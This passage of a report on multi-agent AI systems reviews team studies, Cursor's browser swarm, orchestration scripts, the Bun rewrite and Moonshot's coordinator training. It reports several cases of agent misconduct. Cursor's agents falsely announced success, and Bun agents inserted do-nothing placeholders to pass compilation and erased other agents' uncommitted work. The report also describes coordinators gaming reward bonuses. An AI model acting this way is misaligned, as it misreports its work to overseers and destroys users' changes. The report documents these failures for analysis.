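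The token budgets may not have been equal either. Kim and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for every arrangement. They also report that centralized teams had less than a third as many successes per token as single agents, despite nearly the same average success rate. These figures are hard to reconcile. If the teams did use more tokens, the comparison favored them, and their results on most of the benchmarks look even worse.

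### What "error amplification" means

*Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu's (2026) summary for Google, also highlights that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. Independent teams did not give 17 times as many wrong answers, though the figure could easily be read that way.

The figures are estimates, based on records of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. Kim and colleagues also compared how often teams and single agents failed, and found a much smaller disadvantage, with teams failing only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often. If a single agent fails on half of its tasks, for example, a team would fail on 55% to 65%. Error amplification also did not predict success by itself once the researchers had accounted for other features of the teams.

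The test put independent teams at rather a disadvantage, because nothing compared or checked their answers. Their results might have been much better if the agents had voted, or if a program had tested each answer and kept one that worked. Teams whose agents checked each other's work averaged 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent.

### When one agent is already good enough

The most useful clue to whether a team would help was how well a single agent did on its own. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that estimates the success rate from features of the model, the task and the team. According to their analysis, extra agents stop helping when a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks.

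This threshold comes from two terms in the formula. In standardized units, the effect of adding agents is +0.040 when the baseline is average, and it falls by 0.236 for each standard deviation the baseline rises above average. The effect is therefore zero when the baseline is 0.040/0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The threshold correctly predicted the effect of teams for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

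The 45% threshold is best treated as a rough guide. It depends on the 0.040, which is very uncertain, with a plausible range of −0.074 to 0.155. There were also only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to resemble each other. When the researchers allowed for this, the term with the 0.236 was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). The general effect of the baseline remained significant, but it is positive and may mean little more than that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team. Some individual results don't fit the rule. Decentralized teams gained 5.6% on WorkBench, where the single agent scored well above 45%, and centralized teams lost 19.2% on Terminal-Bench, where it scored well below.

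Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) published this research in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The journal article has the same authors, 260 combinations and statistical fit, so it doesn't count as a second study that confirms the first. In it, they call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which seems about right.

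The journal title could also wrongly suggest that teams will matter less and less as models improve. A better model may handle last year's task alone, but people will then give it harder tasks, on which its success rate may be low again.

### Predicting the best arrangement

The full formula in Kim and colleagues' study has 20 parameters and accounts for 37% of the variation in success rates among combinations not used to fit it. A simpler version, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, accounts for 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little. An earlier version of the study, with four benchmarks and 180 combinations, had a figure of 51%, according to Kim and Liu. The drop after the researchers added two benchmarks suggests that the formula depends quite a lot on which tasks they include.

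The formula is better at ranking the arrangements. It picked the best one in 87% of the held-back cases, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a prediction from the model's ability alone. But those cases came from the same models and benchmarks that the researchers had used to fit it. When Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the formula chose the hybrid team every time and predicted 56% success. Hybrid teams achieved 39% to 44%, and a centralized or decentralized team always did better.

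All three newer models gained from working in a team. The best team raised the success rate from 36% to 50% with Gemini 3 Pro, from 34% to 48% with Gemini 3 Flash, and from 45% to 48% with GPT-5.2. The small gain for GPT-5.2 fits the threshold quite well, since that model was already at 45%. An operator would learn more from a trial with the actual model and task than from the formula.

Most of the teams had three workers, but the researchers also tried up to nine agents with two older Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and centralized teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less from each agent added beyond five. Across the arrangements, the number of turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7, so doubling the number of agents more than tripled the turns. If this trend continued, ten agents would need about 157 turns, compared with seven for one agent.

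Kim and colleagues conclude that a fixed token budget imposes a hard limit of three or four agents. This is unsurprising, because 4,800 tokens spread over 157 turns would leave about 30 tokens per turn, roughly enough for a sentence or two. An operator can avoid this limit by giving each new agent its own budget, but the coordinator still has to read everything the agents send back.

### When no agent has all the facts

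Dividing a job among agents also divides the information, as when the worker on lot eight didn't know the function's second name. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much this kind of division can cost. They wrote 32 types of puzzle, such as finding a way through a maze or scheduling meetings, and meant nearly all of them to be easy for one agent with all the information. They then gave half the information to each of two copies of the same model, which had to solve the puzzle by exchanging messages. The collaboration tax is

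tax = score of one agent with everything − score of two agents with half each

When the information was divided between a pair of agents, the 11 models lost on average about 28% of their single-agent score. The weakest models lost about half. The loss was greatest on puzzles about routes and maps, where one wrong step can ruin everything that follows. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs on constraint-satisfaction puzzles, so dividing the information doesn't always lower scores.

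Sun and colleagues also gave both halves of each puzzle to a single agent, without merging them first. The agent kept 93% to 99% of its full score, so most of the loss came from the exchange between agents rather than from having to fit the halves together.

The agents in failed pairs often stated facts that neither half contained, or didn't ask for the facts they lacked. They also tended to propose an answer before writing down what they jointly knew, and to accept each other's answers without checking. In one map puzzle, an agent mixed up the rows and columns when it listed the walls it could see. Its partner corrected some other coordinates and checked the proposed route step by step, but never questioned the list of walls, so the pair agreed on a route based on an incorrect map.

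Sun and colleagues recovered about 38% of the loss by using a longer prompt. It told the agents to give a source for every fact, ask for specific missing information, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and redo the reasoning before accepting one. The conversations had slightly fewer turns, but the messages contained over 40% more text.

The study measures the drawbacks of dividing information between agents but leaves out most of the possible benefits. The puzzles were small enough for one agent to handle, so the pairs had no chance to benefit from splitting a large job or relieving an overfull context window. A real swarm might have similar drawbacks and still do better than a single agent.

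It is harder still when the facts that all the agents know favor the wrong choice. In a test from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favored the worse option, but facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. The agents discussed the options and then voted. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups using the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, less than the 50% expected from choosing at random. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

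Anthropic points out that groups of people make the same mistake. Members either keep their own information to themselves or give up on it once the others seem to agree. Agreement among agents is therefore weak evidence if they all started with the same shared material. A coordinator could ask each worker to report what it alone has found before anyone proposes an answer, although Anthropic didn't test this.

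It isn't clear that more capable models will solve the problem. They lost less in Sun and colleagues' puzzles, and Mythos 5 was far ahead in Anthropic's test. But *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), which studied eight models whose agents were told to help others and gave up nothing by doing so, found that capability did not predict cooperation. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports a fall of nearly half when coding agents work in pairs, so they may lose even more than the agents in the puzzles.

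### When a swarm can spend more

Equal budgets make comparisons between arrangements fair, but people often use many agents in order to spend more on a problem. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes an early example. Claude Opus 4 planned the research and started several copies of the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, which searched in parallel. On Anthropic's internal test, the system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone.

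One question was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The coordinator split the companies among the workers, who found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed. This is an almost ideal task for a swarm because finding one company's board doesn't depend on knowing another's.

The system was expensive to run. Anthropic reported that single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, while multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, nearly four times the single-agent figure. On BrowseComp, another test of finding obscure information, token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the 90.2% gain therefore probably came from the extra tokens, and a single agent with the same budget might have closed part of the gap. Anthropic also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet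 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget on Sonnet 3.7 did, so using a better model can be an alternative to adding agents.

Anthropic's early coordinators were bad at judging how many workers they needed, and sometimes started 50 for a simple question. The developers added rules to the prompt that called for one agent to find a simple fact, two to four for a direct comparison, and more than ten for complex research. They considered most coding tasks a poor fit for multiple agents at the time, because they had fewer parts that could run in parallel and the models were not yet good at coordinating. Those models are now very old, so the research system is most useful as evidence of why developers became interested in swarms.

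In a more recent experiment from Anthropic's 2026 study, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum for coordinating and reviewing one another's findings. They made their own tools and came to specialize in particular kinds of flaw. With Claude Mythos Preview, this swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that worked separately on assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million.

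The swarm found three times as many flaws per token, but the separate agents were told to search only the core directories of each project, and about half of the swarm's findings were elsewhere. Within the core directories, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so using both methods would find more than either alone. The experiment changed both where agents could look and whether they could talk to each other, and it is better evidence for letting them choose where to look than for letting them talk.

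### What the tests leave out

Most of the controlled tests used tasks that one agent could finish quickly. The single agents in Kim and colleagues' study needed about seven turns on average, and 4,800 tokens is less than 0.5% of a million-token context window. Some of the best reasons to use a swarm arise only in much longer jobs, when the material no longer fits in one window or an agent starts to lose track of what it has read. Short tasks also give agents little chance to write and share tools, so the comparison leaves out the savings from sharing them.

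The teams were also small. A study with three workers and a limit of nine agents can't show what happens with 100 without extrapolating far beyond the data. Success rates also don't measure speed, and a swarm that is no more accurate than one agent may still be worth having if it takes one hour instead of ten.

Most of the models are out of date too. The strongest in Kim and colleagues' main experiment were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and developers have since released much better ones. The gap between Mythos 5 and the other models in Anthropic's group discussions shows how quickly findings about teamwork can become obsolete. The finding that strictly sequential tasks gain little from a team will probably last longer, because it depends more on the task than on the model.

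### Questions to ask about a task

Before starting a swarm, an operator can learn a lot from a few questions and a small trial:

1. How often does one agent succeed? If it manages about half of a sample of tasks or more, better instructions or a better model may help more than a team. The sample should be reasonably large, because a success rate from 20 tasks can easily be wrong by 20 percentage points.
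2. How long is the critical path? Dividing the total work by its length gives the greatest possible speed-up. If the answer is two or three, there is little point in using dozens of agents.
3. Could each worker finish its part using only its brief and its own files? If workers would constantly need to ask each other questions, it is probably better to keep those parts together.
4. Does all the relevant material fit comfortably in one context window? If it does, a single agent avoids the losses that come from dividing information.
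5. Is the goal to cover a lot of ground or to find one very good answer? Many agents can usually help with a long list of separate items. A search for the best design may depend on a long chain of improvements, though several independent attempts can still be worthwhile.
6. Is there a cheap way to check the results? A swarm produces more answers than one agent, which is an advantage only if someone or something can tell the good ones from the bad.
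7. What could one agent do with the swarm's entire budget? The fairest single-agent baseline has the same model, tools and total number of tokens, and enough time to use them.
8. Does doubling the number of agents still help? An operator can start with a handful, time the job and try twice as many. If the running time barely falls, the swarm is already big enough.

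## Dividing the work among agents

When an operator uses several agents, someone or something has to decide which agent does what, and in what order. The four common designs differ mainly in what makes those decisions and where the results go.

| Design | What decides the next step | Where results go | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equals with a shared list | Each agent, by claiming a task | The shared list and files | Many small, separate tasks |
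| One coordinator | The coordinator, after reading each result | The coordinator's context window | A few parts whose results may change the plan |
| A tree of coordinators | Each coordinator, for its own part | The context window one level up | A goal too large for one agent to plan in detail |
| An orchestration script | A program | Variables in the program | The same steps repeated for many items |

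### Equals with a shared list

In the simplest design, every agent has the same role. It claims a task from a list of open tasks, finishes it and claims another. There is no coordinator whose context window can fill up, and adding an agent only means starting another copy. Socket's swarm of about 30 agents works roughly like this, but its tasks are small and most are already on GitHub as bug reports.

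Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, tried the same design on a much bigger goal, building a web browser from scratch. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Cursor's Wilson Lin describes starting with a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5. The agent wrote good code in small pieces but lost track of the project and often announced success when it was far from finished.

Lin then set up a group of equal agents with a shared file that showed which agent was doing what. To claim a task, an agent had to lock the file, make its entry and release the lock. This was meant to stop two agents from editing the file at once. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) that agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and that some edited the file without a lock. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time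 waiting.

Lin next removed the locks. Any agent could read the file at any time, but it couldn't write to the file if another agent had changed it since it last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks. They made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for making the whole browser work.

The problem with locks looks fixable, because ordinary software can assign each task to one agent and take it back after a time limit, so agents don't have to remember to release locks. Agents' tendency to avoid hard tasks is more serious, because with a shared list no agent is responsible for the overall result. That matters a lot when someone first has to work out what a browser needs, but not much for a list of separate bug reports.

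### A coordinator that delegates turn by turn

A coordinator that chooses the next step after reading each result can change the plan as soon as a result shows that the plan was wrong. This design is also the easiest to try, because many coding tools include it and the user only has to describe the goal.

The weakness of using a coordinator is that every result enters its context window. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes what can go wrong when a model plans and carries out a long job in one window. It may stop after 35 of the 50 items in a security review and declare the job done. It tends to favor its own findings when checking them. It can also drift from the original goal, especially after the harness summarizes the conversation and leaves out an instruction, such as what not to change. Anthropic was introducing a product meant to help with these problems, but Cursor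 ran into similar ones.

After the equal agents failed, Lin gave them separate roles. A planner laid out the work, a lead agent assigned it to workers, and a judge decided at the end of each round whether to start another. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round lasted as long as its slowest worker, and agents that had taken a bad approach couldn't change it until the next round.

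Lin therefore gave the planning to the lead agent and removed the judge, leaving a single coordinator that ran continuously. It soon began to pause at random, do the workers' tasks itself, hand out only a few narrow tasks and claim that the project was complete. Lin attributes this to the coordinator having too many jobs at once, including planning, research, code review and merging. This explanation is based on watching the system rather than on an experiment, but splitting up the coordinator's job did work better.

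### A tree of coordinators and workers

In Cursor's final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. If part of the goal is large enough, the planner starts a subplanner for it, and the subplanner can start others. Workers pick up individual tasks, each in its own copy of the repository, and don't communicate with one another. When a worker finishes, it sends one report to the planner that requested the task. The report covers what the worker did and anything worrying or unexpected it found. The planner can respond by creating more tasks.

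A tree of agents can grow without overloading any planner. If each planner oversees ten agents, a root planner and ten subplanners can run 100 workers, and another level of planners would allow 1,000. But each level adds some delay and another report that may leave out an important detail.

The browser agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code in about 1,000 files. They made about ten million tool calls, or roughly 1,000 a minute, and up to 1,000 commits an hour. Lin writes that most runs peaked at several hundred agents, but Willison's interview about the project, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), gives a peak of about 2,000. Lin's January post describes a judge at the end of each cycle, but according to the later post, Cursor had removed it.

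The browser was only a demonstration, and its million lines of code are little evidence of its quality. Cursor's chief executive said that it "kind of works", according to Fortune (2026), and Lin wrote in July that it had fallen "far short of polished software". It was still an impressive result for its time. Willison (2026) recalled having predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029, and the technology news site The Decoder judged Cursor's browser to be roughly the quality he had in mind.

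Lin blames some of the browser's faults on the instructions. The first version did not support JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, and its basic structure turned out unsuitable for a full browser. When the instructions told agents to implement the official web standards, they spent time on obscure features that few sites use. They paid little attention to speed until Lin explicitly asked for it and enforced time limits. They also used existing code libraries for parts they could have written themselves, so Lin later listed the libraries they must not use.

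Some of Lin's advice on wording instructions is useful for any coordinator. The prompt "Generate many tasks" produced only a few, while "Generate 20-100 tasks" led the planner to attempt much more. Firm limits, such as forbidding partial implementations, worked better than reminders to finish the job. Clear instructions matter more in a tree of agents than with a single agent, because a planner that misunderstands the goal passes the mistake on to every agent below it.

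### Small contexts or parallel work?

In *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026), a post mainly about a later swarm that rebuilt the SQLite database, Lin suggests that a tree helps by reducing what each agent has to keep in its context window. A single agent needs room for the overall goal, its place in the plan and the details of the code. In a tree, planners don't fill their windows with code, and workers don't need the whole plan. Lin suspects that this division matters more than having many agents work at the same time.

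This is plausible and fits the evidence that models recall less from a long context, but Cursor hasn't really tested it. Lin's July post compares an older version of the swarm with a newer one, and several mixes of models, but not a swarm with a single agent. Kim and colleagues' comparisons don't settle the question either, because their tasks were too short to fill a context window.

A good test would separate small contexts from parallel work by comparing three arrangements on the same long project:

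- a single agent that works in one context window and summarizes when the window is full
- a tree of planners and workers in which only one agent runs at a time
- the same tree with all its agents running in parallel

All three would need the same model, the same total number of tokens and no time limit, and hidden tests would grade the code. If the one-at-a-time tree did as well as the parallel tree and better than the single agent, Lin would be right. Running agents in parallel would then only save time, and an operator in no hurry could use a tree that runs only a few agents at once.

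### Orchestration scripts

The coordinators described so far are language models that choose each step as they go. An orchestration script puts most of those choices in a program, which a model usually writes at the start of the job. Anthropic added this feature, called "dynamic workflows", to Claude Code in May 2026. GitHub added a feature with the same name to Copilot, its coding assistant, in October. GitHub's *Dynamic workflows in Copilot CLI and the Copilot app* (2026) defines a workflow as a program that combines automated steps with agents for the parts that need judgment.

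OpenClaw, software for running AI agents, has a similar feature called Swarm. Its developers chose to use ordinary code with loops and conditions instead of inventing a special language for workflows, according to *Swarms*, their design record from July 2026.

The simplified script below replaces an outdated function throughout the project's 200 files. Each call to `agent` starts a new agent with an empty context window and waits for its answer.

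```
files    = agent("List every source file in the project")
todo     = files
accepted = {}
notes    = {}

repeat up to 3 times, while todo is not empty:
    in parallel, for each file in todo:
        change  = agent("Replace calls to the old function", file, notes[file])
        verdict = agent("Find reasons why this change is wrong", file, change)
        if verdict says the change is correct:
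            accepted[file] = change
        otherwise:
            notes[file] = problems listed in verdict
    todo = files that are not in accepted

return accepted, todo
```

The script begins with an agent that lists the files, because in Claude Code the script can't read files or run commands itself.

The script then fans out, starting an agent for each of the 200 files. The harness runs as many at once as its limit allows and queues the rest. As soon as an agent finishes its file, a second agent checks the change. The second agent hasn't seen the first one's reasoning, and its only job is to find faults.

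If the second agent has objections, the file stays on the list, and a new agent tries again in the next round with those objections in its prompt. The next round can't start until the slowest file in the current one is done. After three rounds, the script stops and returns the accepted changes and a list of any unfinished files.

Suppose the reviewers reject 30 of the 200 changes in the first round, five of the next 30, and none of the last five. The script then starts 1 + 400 + 60 + 10 = 471 agents. If the reviewers rejected every change in every round, it would start 1,201.

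The reviewer has to give its verdict in a fixed format, which the script can specify, because a program can't reliably interpret prose. Claude Code gives an agent five attempts to produce a valid answer, according to Anthropic's documentation, *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*. OpenClaw allows one correction.

Work is easily lost when an agent crashes. In Claude Code, a crashed agent in a parallel step leaves an empty result. A sample script in Anthropic's documentation checks files for missing login protection and discards empty results at the end, so if an agent crashed, its file would be missing from the report without warning. The pseudocode above avoids this by identifying which files have no accepted change. OpenClaw's documentation similarly recommends a JavaScript function that waits for every worker and records failures, because the more common one stops waiting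 at the first failure.

Anthropic describes several other patterns that a script can use. One agent can classify each item so that the script can send it to a suitable specialist. Several agents can attempt the same task in different ways, with a judge comparing the results two at a time until one wins. The same kind of tournament can sort 1,000 support requests, too many for one prompt, by severity. If the amount of work is unknown, as in a search for bugs, the script can keep starting rounds until the agents find nothing new.

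### What scripts gain

A script coordinates agents through the same steps every time. In *Dynamic Workflows* (2026), Sizikov converts a customer-service demonstration from written instructions into a Copilot workflow. One agent translates the customer's message, and another judges whether it is positive, negative or neutral. The program then looks up which of three agents should reply. In the old version, an agent had to follow a written description of this procedure, and agents occasionally fail to follow instructions. In the new version, the judging agent can still misjudge a message, but every message it labels as negative goes to the same agent for a reply.

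A user can save a script that worked and run it again or share it with colleagues. Claude Code prevents scripts from using the current time or random numbers so that a relaunched script makes the same calls, though the agents' answers may still differ.

Scripts also keep the main agent's context small. If each of the 400 agents in the first round returns 1,500 tokens, a main agent that reads every result takes in 600,000 tokens. A script stores those results in variables and returns only the final answer to the main agent.

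The third benefit is that limits are explicit, and the harness enforces them whatever the script contains:

| | Claude Code | OpenClaw Swarm | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once | 16 by default, up to 256 | 32 by default, up to 1,000 | Adjustable |
| Agents in total | 1,000 per run | 200 per group by default, up to 100,000 | Adjustable |
| Other controls | Warning above 25 agents or 1.5 million tokens | 50 unfinished agents per group by default | Approximate spending cap and a limit on running time |

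The worst case of 1,201 agents would exceed Claude Code's limit. OpenClaw's default limit wouldn't cover even the first round, so the script would have to give each agent several files. OpenClaw recommends that every loop also have its own limit, with the total limit as a last resort. It advises against letting workers start other workers, because its limits and progress displays are designed for a single level.

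### What scripts lose

A script can carry out a bad plan on a large scale. Suppose the prompt doesn't mention that some files call the outdated function by a second name. All 200 agents may miss those calls, and the reviewers have little reason to notice because their prompt has the same gap. A coordinator that reads the first ten results might spot the problem and change the instructions for the other 190 files. A script can only respond to conditions its author thought of, but it can include a step in which an agent checks some results and decides whether to continue.

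Changing the plan midway is also harder. A user can't give a Claude Code workflow new instructions while it runs, and has to stop it, edit the script and relaunch it. The relaunched workflow reuses saved results from finished agents up to the first agent whose prompt has changed, then runs that agent and every later one again. A failed agent has the same effect, so if the fifth of 200 agents fails, a relaunch repeats that agent and the 195 after it. OpenClaw's workers also can't take new instructions once they have started.

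Anthropic suggests trying a workflow on a single directory first, and running each stage as a separate workflow if a person needs to approve its results before the next begins. It also says that workflows can use many more tokens, and that most ordinary coding tasks don't need five reviewers.

Anthropic's launch post and documentation include no measurements comparing scripts with coordinators that delegate turn by turn. The reasons for using scripts are sensible, but the best evidence that they work on a large job comes from a single case.

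### The Bun rewrite

Bun is a widely used program for building and running JavaScript software. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used dynamic workflows to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. He described the work in detail that July in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner works at Anthropic, which has owned Bun since December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so this is a company's account of its own product.

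Many of Bun's bugs came from mistakes in managing memory, such as using memory after the program had released it or forgetting to release it. Zig programmers have to arrange most of this cleanup themselves. Rust does much of it automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the remaining mistakes before the program can run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimated that translating them by hand would take three engineers about a year.

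Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide for the other agents. Then about 50 workflows did most of the work over 11 days. In nearly every stage, one agent made a change, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections.

| Stage | What the agents worked through | Main check besides the two reviewers |
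|---|---|---|
| Preparation | How long each piece of data must stay in memory | Sumner read the results |
| Trial | 3 files | The original Zig files and the guide |
| Translation | All 1,448 Zig files | The original Zig files and the guide |
| Compilation | About 16,000 errors | The compiler |
| First runs | Crashes in each of Bun's commands | Running the command |
| Local tests | About 100 test files at a time | Bun's existing tests |
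| Final tests | Failures on Linux, macOS and Windows | The full set of tests on each system |

At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each, or 64 in total, according to Sumner. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, describes "hundreds of agents working in parallel", but Sumner's account is later and fuller, and probably more reliable. Translation took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. When Sumner first ran the full tests, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number had fallen to 23.

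The full translation went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the repository, and some of them ran Git commands that set aside or erased everyone's uncommitted changes. Giving each agent its own copy would have filled the disk. Sumner had Claude change the workflow to forbid those commands, and later split the work among four copies with 16 agents in each.

Another problem appeared when agents had to make the code compile. Some replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which compiled but did nothing, and wrote long comments to justify these workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. The scripts had spread one bad interpretation to many agents, but they also made it possible to correct it everywhere by changing one prompt.

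Sumner merged the new version on May 14, after it had passed all of Bun's tests on all three operating systems with none skipped or deleted. The Linux run included 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million separate checks. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices, or about 31 cents per line of the original program. That figure excludes Sumner's time and the work done after the merge.

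By July 8, Bun's developers knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, an assertion, a type of check, always runs the code inside it in Zig. Claude translated one into a Rust form that is removed from the finished program. The code inside it also added a file to a list, so the list was incomplete and automatic page updates stopped working in some projects, though the test version of the program still worked.

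Another fault came from a placeholder number that an agent had left in the code, labelled as such in a comment. It reduced the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Neither the two reviewers nor the full test suite caught it.

However, the new version fixed 128 bugs that were in the last Zig release. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. Some of these improvements came from work done after the merge. That work also included 11 rounds of security review.

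Some outside evidence suggests that the new version works in practice. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, found the new Bun in a copy of Claude Code, including the names of 563 Rust files. Sumner reports that Claude Code had used it since June 17 and that hardly anyone noticed. At that point, other users could get it only as a preview release.

Bun was an unusually good fit for a script because the old program showed exactly what each new file should do, most files could be translated separately, and the existing tests worked for either language. Cursor's browser agents had none of these advantages, since they had to decide what to build and how the parts should fit together. So the two projects don't show that scripts are better than trees.

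Sumner also did a lot of coordinating, spending most of the 11 days watching the workflows, reading their results and having Claude edit the scripts when something went wrong. Sumner generally changed the process instead of correcting the code by hand. The scripts handled the repetitive work, but Sumner decided what the next one should do and, with about 50 workflows instead of one, had many chances to revise the plan.

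## Training models to coordinate

Sumner could correct a recurring mistake in all the Bun agents by changing one prompt, but someone had to notice the mistake first. Another option is to train the model over many attempts, so that it learns when to delegate and what information to pass on.

### Why instructions may not be enough

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, became interested in training coordinators after running into the limits of handwritten rules. In June 2025, according to the company's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, an employee was trying to get Kimi to collect daily stock-market information. After writing about a hundred lines of if-then rules, the employee realized they were effectively writing a multi-agent system by hand.

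A good model can also do worse when it works in a team. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which a coordinator can add up to eight workers that share files and a message board. They tested it with two existing models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, and each scored lower on 12 of 16 benchmarks than it did alone. Some of the loss may come from unfamiliar tools rather than poor teamwork, but training could help with either.

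The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely.

### Why training a team is hard

Suppose ten workers look up the board members of different companies, and the final list is wrong. One worker may have misread a page, or the coordinator may have given that worker vague instructions or dropped a correct result. A single score for the whole job doesn't show which error occurred, so training on it also discourages the workers that searched correctly. Likewise, when the list is correct, training can reward a worker whose mistake didn't affect the result. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

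When all the agents are trained at once, each must also adapt to others that are still changing. The coordinator may learn to write briefs that suit its workers, but the workers may then change so that those briefs no longer suit them.

A coordinator can also learn to stop delegating, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. Early in training it delegates badly, so it may score higher when it does everything itself. Training then reinforces working alone before the coordinator has learned to use workers well.

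### Training only the coordinator

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team, describes Moonshot's method, Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). PARL trains only the coordinator. The workers are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the coordinator treats their answers as outside information, like search results. When a worker fails, the coordinator learns to assign work that these particular workers can do. To save computing, Moonshot began with small models as workers and moved to larger ones later.

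The reward for each attempt has three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The main term, r_perf, measures how good the final answer is. r_parallel is a bonus for starting workers. The bonus counters serial collapse by making the coordinator try delegation often enough to improve at it.

With that bonus alone, a coordinator could raise its score by starting dozens of workers with nothing useful to do. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism, and r_finish discourages it by rewarding assigned tasks that workers complete. A coordinator could presumably still collect both bonuses by handing out trivial tasks. But the weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the quality of the answer.

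The training tasks also favored delegation, though they didn't include instructions to delegate. Some involved many independent sources, and others had several lines of reasoning for the coordinator to combine at the end. Others required analyzing long documents or downloading many files. A single agent working in sequence would struggle to finish these tasks within its step limit.

### Counting critical steps

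The limit on steps applies the idea of the critical path. Moonshot divides an attempt into stages, in each of which the coordinator acts and may start a group of workers. The number of critical steps is

critical steps = Σ (coordinator's steps in the stage + steps of the slowest worker in the stage)

Suppose a coordinator starts three workers that take 6, 8 and 20 steps. The coordinator reads their results, starts two more workers to fill gaps, and then writes the answer.

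| Stage | Coordinator's steps | Workers' steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 1 | 6, 8 and 20 | 21 |
| Filling gaps | 1 | 5 and 5 | 6 |
| Writing the answer | 1 | None | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 44 | 28 |

The agents take 47 steps in total, but only 28 of them are critical. If the coordinator splits the 20-step search evenly between two workers, the first stage falls to 11 critical steps and the whole task to 18. A coordinator with a limit of 20 critical steps therefore has to find and divide the longest piece of work.

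The count is only a rough measure of time, since a step may be a quick search or a long download. It also leaves out most of the cost, because fifty workers that each take 20 steps add no more to the count than one worker that takes 20.

### What Kimi's swarm gained

Moonshot compared the trained swarm with a single Kimi K2.5 agent on three sets of tasks. These included WideSearch, which tests broad information gathering, and in-house tests that cover web searches, bulk downloads, reading more than 100 documents and writing very long texts.

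| Test | One agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| BrowseComp, with one agent clearing its history when necessary | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's in-house tests | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The report's text gives the swarm's gain on BrowseComp as 17.8 points, but the single agent that scored 74.9% is a fairer comparison. That agent discarded its accumulated history when its context became too long, and it scored only 3.5 points below the swarm. Most of the 17.8 points may therefore come from avoiding a full context window, which a single agent can also do in cruder ways. The WideSearch comparison has the same problem, because Moonshot counted a task as failed if the single agent exceeded its context window, according to Kimi's launch post.

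On BrowseComp, the coordinator could take at most 15 steps, too few for a long search of its own, so it had to delegate. Each worker could take up to 100 steps. On WideSearch, the coordinator and the workers could each take up to 100. The swarm could have up to 100 workers and make up to 1,500 tool calls in one task. Moonshot didn't hold total tokens equal, and Kim and colleagues' comparisons at equal budgets suggest that this matters a lot.

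The speed gains are more convincing. The swarm reached a given WideSearch score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as one agent, with the largest gain at the highest score. As the target score rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's running time roughly quadrupled, while the swarm's stayed fairly low. However, the launch post gives the same range as a reduction in critical steps, which it says translates into time, so it isn't clear how much the figure is based on timing real runs.

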